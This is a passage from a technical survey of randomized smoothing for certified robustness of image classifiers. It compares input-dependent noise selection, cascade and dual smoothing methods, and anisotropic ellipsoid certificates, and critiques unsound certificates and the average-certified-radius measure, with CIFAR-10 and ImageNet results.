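Neither term is the certified radius, so training does not directly maximize it. In high dimension, the second term also heavily penalizes small departures from the target σ. For a CIFAR-10 image, a σ 10% below the target adds 32 to the divergence, while the cross-entropy of a random guess among ten classes is 2.3. If the experiments used the loss as printed, the selector could barely move σ away from the target unless λ was almost zero.

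On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 copies per image, the selector gave higher certified accuracy than fixed noise when the attacker could not influence its choice of σ. When the attacker could, its certified accuracy was close to that of fixed noise at small radii and lower at large ones.

A selector can also learn from certified radii. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun and colleagues certify each CIFAR-10 training image at three noise levels, with only 100 noisy copies per level, and train a selector on the results. The training targets are graded by radius, so a wrong choice is penalized less if it would reduce the image's certified radius only slightly. Such a selector needs no search at test time, but preparing the targets took six hours on one graphics card for CIFAR-10 and 42 hours on 128 cards for ImageNet.

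### What the average certified radius rewards

Much of the evidence for input-dependent noise is a higher ACR. In their 2024 critique of this measure, Sun and colleagues compare two classifiers on a task with two equally common classes and σ = 1. One always returns the same class, so it is right on half of the inputs, with p_A = 1. The other is right on every input, with p_A = 0.9. Which classifier has the higher ACR depends on the number of noisy copies.

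| Copies per input | Same class every time | Right on every input |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

Beyond 200 copies the useless classifier always has the higher ACR, and with the usual 100,000 it leads by 1.91 to 1.27.

Sun and colleagues then tested whether concentrating on easy images is enough to match the methods with the highest ACR. They changed ordinary training on noisy images in three ways. After a warm-up period, they discarded the training images with low p_A, and they showed the network images with large certified radii more often. When the network classified a noisy image correctly, they also replaced the noise with similar noise of the same length that made the network misclassify the image.

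The resulting networks had the highest ACR on CIFAR-10 at all three noise levels tested. With σ = 0.5, ACR rose from 0.562 for ordinary training to 0.760, while accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 68.7% to 59.3%. On ImageNet, the changes produced 85% to 97% of the improvement that the best earlier methods had achieved.

With σ = 0.5, however, these networks tripled certified accuracy at radius 1.5, from 9.4% to 29.0%. This is valuable to anyone who needs large radii, so the improvement was not just an artifact of the measure. In a separate comparison, discarding hard images, with no other change, raised accuracy on unperturbed images from 65.7% to 68.4% at σ = 0.5 but lowered it from 51.5% to 46.8% at σ = 1.

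Sun and colleagues propose two replacements for ACR. If the number of copies and the error rate are fixed, they recommend reporting certified accuracy at each radius, using the best σ for that radius. If either varies, they recommend reporting the distribution of p_A over the test set. One model is then better than another at any number of copies if, for every p between 0.5 and 1, its p_A is at least p on a larger share of inputs.

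The distribution of p_A alone does not determine the certified radii when σ differs between inputs. An input with p_A = 0.9 at σ = 1 has a certified radius of 1.28, while one with p_A = 0.99 at σ = 0.5 has a radius of only 1.16. Certified accuracy at each radius remains a fair measure, and the table gives it for the two searches on CIFAR-10, using networks trained on noisy images.

| Reported by | Choice of σ | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
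|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alfarra and colleagues | Fixed | 58.3% | 40.1% | 20.2% | 7.3% | 0% |
| Alfarra and colleagues | Gradient ascent | 64.5% | 47.8% | 27.6% | 8.0% | 1.2% |
| Kung and Chen | Fixed | 55% | 41% | 23% | 9% | 0% |
| Kung and Chen | Gradient ascent | 56% | 44% | 23% | 8% | 0% |
| Kung and Chen | QCRS | 64% | 54% | 31% | 11% | 2% |

The largest gains are at radii up to 1.0, so the searches help many images of moderate difficulty, not just the easiest ones. Alfarra and colleagues chose the number of search steps that gave the best results, which may slightly overstate the benefit of gradient ascent. But their fixed-noise figures use the best of three noise levels at each radius, so a developer could not have matched the search by choosing one of those levels in advance.

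## Keeping the proof valid when the noise depends on the input

The theorem of Cohen and colleagues compares noisy copies of x with noisy copies of x + δ at the same noise level. A method that chooses the level separately for each input breaks this condition. Let σ(x) be the level it chooses for x, and let g(z, σ) be the class that wins the vote at z under noise level σ. The theorem guarantees that g(x + δ, σ(x)) equals g(x, σ(x)) for every δ shorter than the certified radius. But a system that receives the perturbed image x + δ does not have access to x, so it chooses the level from x + δ and returns g(x + δ, σ(x + δ)), which the theorem does not cover.

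### A certified radius that is false

Súkeník and colleagues give a counterexample in two dimensions. The base classifier returns class 1 inside a circle of radius 1 around the origin and class 0 elsewhere. The input is the point (50, 0). Even with more noise, noisy copies of this input rarely land in the circle, so the formula gives a larger radius as σ increases, and a search for the best σ keeps raising σ for as long as its settings allow. At σ = 20, the formula already gives a radius of about 77.

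The origin lies within that radius, at a distance of 50. When the search starts there with σ = 0.25, nearly all noisy copies fall inside the circle and the search lowers σ further, so the system predicts class 1, even though the certificate at (50, 0) guaranteed class 0. The certificate would have been correct for a system that used σ = 20 everywhere, because at that level only 0.12% of the origin's noisy copies fall inside the circle.

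The counterexample applies to the first version of the search by Alfarra and colleagues, who later acknowledged the problem. Súkeník and colleagues concede that the counterexample is extreme. It shows that the radii reported for real images are unproven, though not that many of them are wrong. This matters because a proof is the only reason to prefer a certified radius to the result of a failed attack.

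### Letting the noise level change slowly

One repair is to prove a new theorem for two different noise levels, σ₀ at x and σ₁ at x + δ. Súkeník and colleagues do this with the Neyman–Pearson lemma. When the levels differ, the likelihood ratio depends on squared distances, so the worst region for the defender no longer has a flat boundary. If σ₁ is smaller than σ₀, class B fills a ball centred at

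x + δ · σ₀²/(σ₀² − σ₁²),

which lies beyond the perturbed input. If σ₁ is larger, class B fills everything outside a ball whose centre lies on the opposite side of x.

In high dimension such a ball can separate the two noise distributions even when δ is zero. Nearly all the noise around a CIFAR-10 image lies in a thin shell, and lowering the noise level by 4% reduces the shell's typical radius from 55.4σ₀ to 53.2σ₀, a drop of about three standard deviations of the noise's distance from the image. If a base classifier returns class B within 53.2σ₀ of the input and class A outside it, p_A is about 0.999 at the original level and one half at the lower level. An image classifier is unlikely to behave like this, but we cannot rule it out from p_A alone.

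For σ₁ below σ₀, Súkeník and colleagues prove that no certificate based on p_A is possible if

σ₁/σ₀ < √( 1 − 2√( −ln(1 − p_A)/d ) ),

where d is the input dimension. The table gives the limits from a slightly sharper version of the theorem. Below these ratios, the proof fails at any distance.

| Data set | p_A = 0.9 | p_A = 0.99 | p_A = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.946 | 0.924 | 0.908 |
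| CIFAR-10 | 0.973 | 0.961 | 0.953 |
| ImageNet | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.994 |

For a CIFAR-10 image with σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.999, the ordinary radius is 1.5. To certify even a radius of 1, the system must use a noise level of at least 0.477 for every image within that distance. The true requirement is stricter because the limits in the table do not account for the perturbation itself.

These limits rule out choosing σ(x) by a noisy search such as that of Alfarra and colleagues, which can return different values of σ when run twice on the same image. For CIFAR-10 at p_A = 0.99, a 4% drop in σ is enough to invalidate the proof.

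To obtain a valid certificate, Súkeník and colleagues require σ(x) to change slowly:

|ln σ(x) − ln σ(x′)| ≤ r‖x − x′‖

for all pairs of inputs. At distance R from x, the level then lies between σ₀e^(−rR) and σ₀e^(rR). They prove that the two ends of this range are the worst cases, so the certificate only has to check those two levels at each distance. The certified radius is the largest R up to which class A keeps its majority at both. This radius can never exceed σ₀Φ⁻¹(p_A), because the half-space from the ordinary proof remains one of the possible base classifiers.

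In high dimension the certified radius is close to

σ₀Φ⁻¹(p_A) / √(1 + 2dr²σ₀²),

because the change in noise level makes the two clouds easier to tell apart, much as a further perturbation at right angles to δ would. On CIFAR-10 with σ₀ = 0.5, r = 0.01 costs about 7% of the radius and r = 0.02 about 21%. With σ₀ = 0.12 the same two values cost less than 2%.

A rate of 0.01 leaves σ almost constant. Two images with noise levels of 0.25 and 0.423 would have to be at least 53 apart, and all-black and all-white CIFAR-10 images are only 55.4 apart. For larger images, the relative difference in σ between two typical images shrinks as 1/√d. Distances between images grow with √d, but so does the noise needed to certify proportionally larger radii, and r then has to shrink in proportion to 1/d.

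Súkeník and colleagues tested a σ(x) that grows with the mean distance from x to its 20 nearest training images. They reasoned that isolated images tend to lie further from the decision boundary. This function meets the condition automatically, since moving x by some distance changes the mean by at most that distance. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, certified accuracy was better than with constant noise at base levels of 0.12 and 0.25, and generally worse at 0.5, as expected from the loss in radius. The main gain was at large radii, where the sampling ceiling cuts off certification with constant noise. Part of this gain may come from more noise, because the average σ(x) on CIFAR-10 was about 5% above the constant level. Accuracy on unperturbed images did not change significantly. Numerical problems kept the method from running on ImageNet.

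The strict limits apply only if the noise level σ differs between x and the perturbed input. Wherever σ is constant, the worst region is a half-space and the ordinary radius holds. The other repairs therefore let σ jump between fixed values and try to control where the jumps occur.

### Remembering certified regions

Wang and colleagues (2021) divide the input space into regions at test time, use one σ throughout each region, and keep every certified ball inside a single region. Alfarra and colleagues adopted a similar scheme after recognizing that their original certificates were unsound. Their system stores every input it has processed, along with its class and certified ball. For a new input, it first searches for σ and computes the class and radius as usual. It then compares the result with each stored ball:

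- If the classes agree, it stores the new ball unchanged, even if the two overlap.
- If the new input lies inside a stored ball with a different class, it takes the stored class, and its own ball shrinks to fit inside the stored one.
- If the new input lies outside a stored ball with a different class but the two balls overlap, it keeps its class, and its ball shrinks until they no longer overlap.

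Suppose the system has stored a "cat" image with a radius of 0.8. If the search labels a new image 0.5 away "dog", the system changes the label to "cat" and gives the image a radius of at most 0.3. A "dog" image 1.0 away keeps its label, but its radius can be at most 0.2.

These rules prevent certified balls with different classes from overlapping, but they protect an image only after the system has processed it. In a typical attack, the system receives the altered image and never sees the original, so no stored ball covers the altered image, and its class depends on the σ the search chooses for it. If the system later receives the original, the system may even have to give it the wrong class, copied from the altered image's ball.

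The answers therefore depend on the order of the inputs, and Súkeník and colleagues point out that an attacker could exploit this. They add that restarting the system erases the guarantees, and that two phones running the same classifier can give contradictory answers unless they share their memories. They think a fair evaluation would report the worst result over all orders of the test set.

The system also slows down as its memory grows. *ANCER* (Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021) uses the same scheme for noise whose shape varies between images, and its running time grows in proportion to the number of stored inputs. Every prediction also needs a full certificate, whereas a system with fixed noise can predict from far fewer noisy copies. Eiras and colleagues suggest using search trees to speed up the comparisons with stored inputs, and starting a fresh memory whenever the developer updates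 the model. They recommend the approach for offline use, where speed matters less.

In the experiments of Alfarra and colleagues, no two test images with different predicted classes had overlapping balls, so the memory changed nothing and all the reported radii are those of the ordinary formula. Eiras and colleagues found few overlaps and abstained whenever one occurred, so that a lucky order of inputs could not improve their results.

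Test images are far apart, so the lack of overlaps is weak evidence that the radii are right. Súkeník and colleagues estimate that all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images could be assigned a radius of 4 or 5, without computing anything, with practically no conflicts. Under the rules of the memory scheme, such a system would count as certified and would outperform every published method. The memory's guarantee does not depend on the formula σΦ⁻¹(p_A), so a larger radius from the formula is not evidence that the classifier is more robust.

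### Cascades of fixed noise levels

*Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Jeong and Shin, 2023) needs no memory, because a fixed rule determines the noise level from the votes. Its cascade has a few noise levels, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and starts with the highest. If one class gets more than half of the votes at that level, the cascade returns that class. Otherwise it tries the next level down, and it abstains if no level produces a majority.

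Suppose the cascade stops at level σ_k with class A. A perturbation can change the answer in only two ways. Class A can lose its majority at σ_k, or another class can gain a majority at one of the higher levels, which the cascade consults first. A majority for A at a higher level does no harm. The certified radius is therefore the smaller of σ_kΦ⁻¹(p_A) and the smallest value of

σ_j Φ⁻¹(1 − p_j)

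over the higher levels σ_j, where p_j is the probability of the strongest class other than A at that level. In practice the procedure uses a lower confidence limit for p_A and upper limits for the rivals.

The higher levels can reduce the radius a great deal. If the cascade stops at σ = 0.25 with p_A = 0.99, that level alone would certify a radius of 0.58. But if a rival class has 40% of the votes at σ = 1, a perturbation of 0.25 could give it a majority there, so the certified radius can't exceed 0.25.

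A wrong majority at a high level is worse, since the cascade returns it without running the more accurate levels below. With σ = 1 alone on CIFAR-10, 43.8% of images had no majority class and 7.6% had a wrong one. The cascade reduced the share with no majority to 5.0% but raised the share with a wrong one to 14.5%. Jeong and Shin therefore fine-tuned the diffusion model that removes the noise before classification. When two noisy copies of a training image led to the same wrong class, the training pushed one of them towards a different class, so that more of these images would have no majority at the high level and would pass to a lower one.

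Predictions at different noise levels must also agree with one another. A cascade of networks that Jeong and Shin had trained separately for each level had an accuracy of 70.7% on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images, compared with 80.5% for a cascade that used one denoiser and classifier at all levels.

The next table gives their certified accuracy on ImageNet with 10,000 noisy copies.

| Noise | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
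|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 78.8% | 61.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.5 | 65.8% | 52.2% | 38.6% | 23.6% | 0% |
| σ = 1 | 30.6% | 25.8% | 20.6% | 17.0% | 12.6% |
| Cascade | 69.0% | 42.4% | 26.6% | 19.0% | 14.6% |
| Cascade, fine-tuned denoiser | 72.5% | 44.0% | 27.5% | 19.9% | 14.1% |

Compared with σ = 1, the cascade more than doubles accuracy on unperturbed images and keeps the large radii. But at radii 0.5 to 1.5 it falls well short of the best fixed noise level, because it stops at the highest level where any class has a majority, however small. An image whose top class gets 55% of the votes at σ = 1 receives a radius of 0.13, although it might have had 0.58 at σ = 0.25.

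The gain of two points at radius 2.0 must come from some difference between the two runs other than the cascade. With 10,000 copies, σ = 0.5 certifies a radius of at most 1.60, so an image reaches 2.0 only if the cascade stops at σ = 1. In that case, its class and radius are the same as without the cascade.

For ℓ∞ perturbations, Lyu and colleagues (2024) split a fixed noise budget between two stages. According to Sun and colleagues, this method adapts little to individual inputs and does not extend to ℓ2 perturbations.

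### Certifying the choice of noise level

*Dual Randomized Smoothing*, by Sun and colleagues, treats the choice of σ as a classification problem and applies randomized smoothing to it. A selector network looks at a noisy copy of the image and votes for one of a few candidate levels. Many noisy copies vote, all with the same fixed noise level σ_e, and the winning candidate becomes σ(x). Since the selector's vote is an ordinary smoothed classifier with constant noise, the ordinary formula gives a radius R_σ within which the choice cannot change. A second vote, with noise at the chosen level, then determines the class and its certified radius R_c. The certified radius of the whole system is

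min(R_σ, R_c).

The proof takes two steps. For any x′ closer to x than both radii,

g(x′, σ(x′)) = g(x′, σ(x)) = g(x, σ(x)).

The first equality holds because the selector makes the same choice at x′ as at x, and the second because the classifier with fixed noise σ(x) is robust up to R_c. If the first certificate is wrong with probability at most β and the second with probability at most α, both are correct with probability at least 1 − α − β, even if both are computed from the same noisy copies. Sun and colleagues also verified the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

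The method's freedom in choosing σ comes from keeping σ constant within the certified ball. They instead attribute it to using a Lipschitz proof rather than the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which led Súkeník and colleagues to such strict limits. But both proofs give the same radius when σ is constant within the ball, and neither would allow σ to vary freely inside it.

Sharing the error rate with the selector barely reduces R_c. With 100,000 copies, σ = 1 and a vote share of 0.99, giving the selector half of the usual 0.1% lowers R_c from 2.290 to 2.288.

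The larger drawback is that the selector must be as robust as the classifier. Sun and colleagues set σ_e to 1, the highest candidate level, so that the sampling ceiling on R_σ is no lower than the one on R_c. To certify a radius of 0.5, the selector then has to make the same choice on at least 69% of noisy copies, rising to 84% for a radius of 1.0 and 97.7% for 2.0. It also has to choose a noise level for every image from heavily noised copies, even when the image needs only a little noise.

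Training therefore has two conflicting aims. Sun and colleagues trained the selector to pick the noise level that gives the largest radius, and penalized it for choosing different levels on noisy copies of the same image. With the penalty, the selector picked the best level less often, but R_σ limited the final radius for fewer images. Certified accuracy rose at large radii and fell slightly at small ones. They then fine-tuned the classifier on images with noise at the levels the selector had chosen.

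The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with candidate levels 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 and 10,000 copies. The fixed levels and the first dual system use the same ready-made denoiser and classifier. The cascade is Jeong and Shin's, with their fine-tuned denoiser.

| Method | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.25 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 35.3% | 0% | 0% |
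| σ = 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 19.5% | 0% |
| σ = 1 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 14.5% | 4.9% |
| Dual, same classifier | 68.3% | 41.3% | 29.0% | 12.7% | 3.5% |
| Cascade, fine-tuned | 76.5% | 39.2% | 28.5% | 16.0% | 5.3% |
| Dual, fine-tuned | 70.5% | 45.3% | 34.2% | 17.8% | 6.7% |

The fine-tuned dual system beats the cascade at every positive radius in the table, by a fifth at radius 0.75, but not on unperturbed images. With the same classifier, however, the dual system does worse than fixed noise with σ = 0.5 at every radius up to 1.25, and worse than σ = 1 at 1.25 and 2.0. After fine-tuning, it still does worse than σ = 0.5 up to radius 1.25 but does better than σ = 1 at radius 2.0. The fixed-noise classifiers were not fine-tuned, which may explain the lead at radius 2.0.

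Accuracy depends a good deal on which noise levels the selector can choose from. With only 0.25 and 0.5, and no fine-tuning, accuracy on unperturbed images was 78.4%, five points higher than with noise fixed at 0.5, and certified accuracy at radii 0.5 to 1.25 stayed within three points of the fixed-noise result. This system can't certify any image at radius 2.0. Adding 0.75 to the three original levels lowered certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 41.3% to 35.0%. The extra level probably splits the selector's votes, which shortens R_σ, and adds little that the neighbouring levels don't already offer.

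On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues used two candidate levels, 0.5 and 1.0.

| Method | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| σ = 1 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Dual, same classifier | 67.8% | 54.6% | 40.4% | 28.0% | 15.6% |
| Cascade, fine-tuned | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
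| Dual, fine-tuned | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

The fine-tuned dual system again beats the cascade at the three radii from 0.5 to 1.5, by a relative 9% to 17%. Fixed noise at σ = 0.5 scores higher than both at those radii but certifies nothing at 2.0, where the cascade scores 25.2% and the dual system 17.0%. The cascade tries σ = 1 first, so an image certified at 2.0 with that noise keeps its radius. In the dual system, the image keeps that radius only if the selector also chooses σ = 1 almost unanimously.

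Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 22.6 seconds on average, 60% longer than the 14.1 seconds for fixed noise. The cascade averaged 20.2 seconds, but its time ranged from 14 to 42 seconds depending on how many levels it tried.

The valid methods have so far not reproduced the gains reported for searched noise levels. On ImageNet, the search by Alfarra and colleagues raised certified accuracy at radii 0.5 to 1.5 by three to five points over the best fixed level for each radius. At the same radii, the cascade and the dual system both have lower certified accuracy than the best fixed level, so they are useful mainly when one system has to cover a wide range of radii. For a single radius known in advance, a fixed noise level chosen for it is simpler and, on this evidence, usually better.

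Part of the shortfall comes from the certificate, since min(R_σ, R_c) can be well below the adaptive classifier's optimal radius. Beyond R_σ the selector may switch to another noise level, but this changes the answer only if a different class is most likely at that level. If every candidate level certifies the same class up to some distance, the selector cannot change the answer within that distance. Checking all the levels would therefore give a second valid radius, though it would require a full set of noisy copies for each level. The system could then use the larger radius, provided the error rate covers every certificate involved.

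## Certifying an ellipsoid instead of a ball

A certified ball extends equally far in every direction, so its radius can't exceed the distance to the nearest point where the answer changes. A better noise level can enlarge the ball only up to this limit, even if the answer stays the same much further out in most other directions. Eiras and colleagues illustrate this with a CIFAR-10 image by plotting the network's score for the correct class in planes through the image. In the plane of the two directions where the score curves most, an ellipse could hardly improve on the best ball. In the plane of the directions where it curves most and least, the ellipse extended much further than the ball.

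To certify an ellipsoid, one smooths with anisotropic noise, whose spread varies with direction. If every input gets the same noise, the proof avoids the problems of input-dependent noise.

### The ellipsoid certificate

Let the noise be Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. In the simplest case Σ is diagonal, so the noise is independent in each coordinate and has its own standard deviation σᵢ there. Eiras and colleagues prove that the smoothed classifier returns the same class at x + δ whenever

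√(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) ≤ ½ (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

For a diagonal Σ, the left-hand side is the length of the perturbation after dividing each coordinate δᵢ by σᵢ. If the right-hand side is r, the certified region is an ellipsoid whose half-axis along coordinate i has length rσᵢ.

The result follows from the ball theorem of Cohen and colleagues by a change of scale. Dividing every coordinate of the input space by its σᵢ gives the noise standard deviation 1 in every direction. The base classifier still returns the same class at each corresponding point, so p_A and p_B do not change. By the ball theorem with σ = 1, the smoothed classifier's prediction stays the same for every rescaled perturbation shorter than r, and scaling back turns this ball into the ellipsoid. For a general Σ, multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) replaces dividing by σᵢ. Because the change of scale is reversible, the ellipsoid is tight in the same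 sense as the ball.

Eiras and colleagues use a Lipschitz proof instead, like that of Salman and colleagues. In *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025) extend the change of scale to any noise distribution that already has a certificate. They describe their certificates as tighter than those from the Lipschitz proof, but the two proofs give identical formulas for Gaussian and uniform noise. They also point out that the guarantee still holds if the noise has a nonzero mean. A nonzero mean adds the same fixed image to every noisy copy, which is equivalent to changing the base classifier, and a well-chosen mean may give a higher p_A.

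For ℓ1 perturbations, the noise is uniform over a box that extends a distance λᵢ either side of the input in coordinate i. The argument for noise on a cube carries over if one divides each change by its own λᵢ, so the answer stays the same as long as

|δ₁|/λ₁ + … + |δ_d|/λ_d ≤ p_A − p_B.

In two dimensions this region is a diamond, stretched along the axis with more noise. In higher dimensions it is a generalized cross-polytope. If λ₁ = 0.5, λ₂ = 2, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the diamond's corners lie 0.4 from the input along one axis and 1.6 along the other. With equal λᵢ and two classes, the formula reduces to the one for noise on a cube.

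### A flat boundary in two dimensions

Suppose an input has two coordinates and the base classifier changes its answer at a vertical line 1 unit to the right of the input. The noise has standard deviation 0.5 horizontally and 2 vertically. Only horizontal noise can move a noisy copy across the line, so p_A = Φ(1/0.5) = 0.977 and r = 2. The certified ellipse has half-axes of 1 horizontally and 4 vertically. Its area is four times that of the unit disc, but the largest disc inside it has radius 1.

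No certificate could give a larger disc, because the smoothed classifier and the base classifier have the same line as their decision boundary. The ellipse gains its extra area by extending parallel to this line, a direction in which an input never reaches the boundary. Increasing the vertical noise would lengthen the ellipse without limit.

The gain depends on matching the noise to the boundary, as the table shows. In the last row, the boundary is still 1 away but runs at 45° to the axes.

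| Boundary | Horizontal noise | Vertical noise | p_A | Half-axes | Area relative to unit disc | Largest disc inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.977 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vertical | 2 | 2 | 0.691 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vertical | 0.5 | 2 | 0.977 | 1 and 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Vertical | 2 | 0.5 | 0.691 | 1 and 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| At 45° | 0.5 | 2 | 0.754 | 0.34 and 1.37 | 0.47 | 0.34 |

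Changing the amounts of horizontal and vertical noise cannot align the ellipse with the slanted boundary. *RANCER*, a successor to the method of Eiras and colleagues, therefore lets the ellipsoid rotate. Spreads of 0.5 across the slanted boundary and 2 along it would again give half-axes of 1 and 4. But rotation requires a full covariance matrix, which has about 23 billion entries for an ImageNet input, so most authors keep the ellipsoid aligned with the pixel axes.

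The largest ball inside the ellipsoid has radius r times the smallest σᵢ. Adding noise in the other directions usually changes p_A, so this ball can shrink or grow. It grows if the added noise makes the base classifier return the winning class more often, and Eiras and colleagues observed this for many images when they fitted the ellipsoid to each one. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing* (2022) concludes that more noise in the other directions does not affect the ball's radius, but that is true only if p_A stays the same.

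### Comparing certified regions

Eiras and colleagues call one certificate superior to another if its region contains all of the other's region and more. An ellipsoid contains a ball exactly when its shortest half-axis is at least as long as the ball's radius, so the ellipse with half-axes of 1 and 4 is superior to the unit disc. Often, neither certificate is superior. For example, an ellipse with half-axes of 0.9 and 40 does not contain the unit disc, nor does the disc contain the ellipse.

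Volume can rank any two regions. The volume of an ellipsoid is r^d·σ₁σ₂…σ_d times the volume of the unit ball, where d is the dimension. To put this on the same scale as a radius, Eiras and colleagues define the proxy radius as

r · (σ₁σ₂…σ_d)^(1/d),

which is the radius of the ball with the same volume. It equals the geometric mean of the half-axes, so it is 2 for the ellipse with half-axes of 1 and 4. For a cross-polytope, λᵢ replaces σᵢ, p_A − p_B replaces r, and the result is the radius of the ℓ1 ball with the same volume.

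Raw volumes are misleading in high dimensions because they grow as the d-th power of length. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, a 1% larger proxy radius multiplies the volume by 1.01³⁰⁷², or about 2 × 10¹³. Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, report a volume 706 orders of magnitude larger than that of Eiras and colleagues' ellipsoids. The next table converts their median volumes for CIFAR-10 into proxy radii, using the unit ball's volume of about 10⁻³⁴⁶⁶.

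| Certified region | Median volume | Proxy radius |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | 10⁻⁴³⁷⁷ | 0.505 |
| Ellipsoid fitted to each image | 10⁻³⁸⁸¹ | 0.732 |
| Projected smoothing | 10⁻³¹⁷⁵ | 1.243 |

The difference of 496 orders of magnitude between the ball and the ellipsoid corresponds to a 45% larger proxy radius, and the further 706 orders of magnitude correspond to another 70%. The ellipsoid figure is optimistic, because Pfrommer and colleagues left out the memory that certificates need to be valid when the noise depends on the input.

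Volumes are even harder to compare when the regions have different shapes. Pfrommer and colleagues also list certified ℓ1 balls, with a median volume of 10⁻⁹⁵⁷³. This is far smaller than the other figures, mostly because of the shape. In 3,072 dimensions, an ℓ1 ball needs a radius of about 42 to match the volume of an ordinary ball of radius 1.

The proxy radius avoids the enormous numbers but can stay large even when the ellipsoid is very short in one direction. Making one of the 3,072 half-axes a thousand times shorter lowers the proxy radius by only 0.2%, so an ellipsoid with a proxy radius of 0.998 may guarantee nothing beyond a distance of 0.001 in one direction. The same problem occurs with the flat boundary in 3,072 dimensions. With a spread of 0.5 across the boundary and 2 in every other direction, the proxy radius is 3.998, although the answer changes at a distance of 1.

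Projected smoothing is an extreme case of this. It reduces each image to 450 principal components, the directions in which the training images vary most, and adds noise only to these. It discards the other 2,622 directions before classifying, so no change along them can affect the answer. The certified region is a cylinder, with an ordinary certified radius in the retained directions and no limit in the discarded ones. Pfrommer and colleagues compute a lower bound on the volume of only the part that lies within the box of valid images.

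This bound barely depends on how robust the classifier is in the retained directions. It is the volume of a ball in those directions times an allowance for the discarded ones, and the allowance shrinks as the ball grows. The product is largest at a radius of at most 0.073, so Pfrommer and colleagues use that radius whenever the certified one is larger. For the same image, certified radii of 0.1 and 2 would therefore give the same reported volume.

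### What the extra volume is worth

An attacker limited only by the ℓ2 length of the perturbation will aim along the ellipsoid's shortest half-axis, so the ellipsoid offers no more protection against this attacker than the largest ball inside it. Hong and colleagues accept this, calling the radius of that ball the conservative, worst-direction certificate and describing volume as an auxiliary measure rather than a formal guarantee.

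Volume gives equal weight to all directions, so it mostly reflects robustness to random perturbations. Smoothed classifiers are already very robust to these. Most noisy copies of a certified CIFAR-10 image keep its class, and at σ = 0.5 they lie about 28 from the image in L2 distance. A random change of length 1 or 2 adds almost nothing to that distance.

Pfrommer and colleagues defend volume as the natural measure of size for a region that isn't a ball, and try to show that the extra directions matter. They restricted an attack to the principal components that account for the last 1% of the variation among CIFAR-10 images. The attack fooled a network trained on noisy images much more often than random changes of the same size did. So these directions contain adversarial examples, and a certificate that covers them rules out real attacks. But the restricted attack needed changes about four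 times as large as an unrestricted attack needed to reach a similar success rate, so an attacker free to choose would use other directions. The attack also targeted the network itself, not a smoothed classifier.

Eiras and colleagues argue that the best certified ball leaves out some changes that a person would not notice. They show altered images that lie outside the ball but inside the ellipsoid, and that people can hardly tell from the originals. However, an attacker who needs to go unnoticed can still use the short axis if small changes along it are just as hard to see.

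*On Certifying Non-uniform Bound against Adversarial Attacks*, a 2019 paper that maximized the volume of certified regions without smoothing, also argues that a separate limit for each input feature is useful even without an attacker, because it shows which features the classifier is sensitive to.

The long axes matter most for security when the attacker can change only some features. The certified radius against such an attacker is r times the smallest σᵢ among those features. In the two-dimensional example, the certified radius is 4 instead of 1 if the attacker can move the input only vertically.

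*Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues, 2021) describes several attackers of this kind. Some attacks on malware detectors add bytes to a program without changing what it does. In a standard data set with 2,381 features per file, these attacks alter only three groups of features. In a credit application, the number of dependants tends to be correlated with age, so changing one without the other may look suspicious.

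To capture such patterns, Erdemir and colleagues measure perturbations by the Mahalanobis distance, √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), where Σ is the covariance matrix of real data. A perturbation counts as small if real examples often differ in the same way. The same expression appears in the ellipsoid certificate, so smoothing with noise of covariance Σ certifies all perturbations below some Mahalanobis distance.

Erdemir and colleagues tested this on a Twitter spammer detector that uses 31 features. After training it on perturbations shaped like the data on legitimate users, they certified 61.8% of samples with ordinary noise and 90.1% with noise of that same shape. With training on perturbations from a ball, the figures were 51.0% and 66.5%. The perturbations had the same average length for both kinds of noise but came from different sets, so the higher figures mean that plausible changes are easier to certify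 against, not that the detector resists more of the same changes. The higher figures may also be too low, because the theorem as printed in their paper gives radii about a quarter smaller than the ellipsoid formula does for 31 features.

The value of these figures depends on whether real attackers stay within the assumed shape. One test suggests that the shape is at least useful for training. Against an attack that modifies actual PDF files, a malware detector trained on perturbations of the matching shape detected 92.9% of the altered files, versus 87.4% for one trained on perturbations from a ball.

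The best ellipsoid against a known attacker can be very different from the one with the largest volume. When Eiras and colleagues maximized volume, the long axes generally fell on background pixels, which matter least to the classification. Erdemir and colleagues instead allow larger changes to the features most closely related to the answer, because attackers have most to gain from changing those. For features that the attacker can't change, it may be best to add no noise, which would probably raise p_A. The certified region then has zero volume, even though it may include more of the changes the attacker can make.

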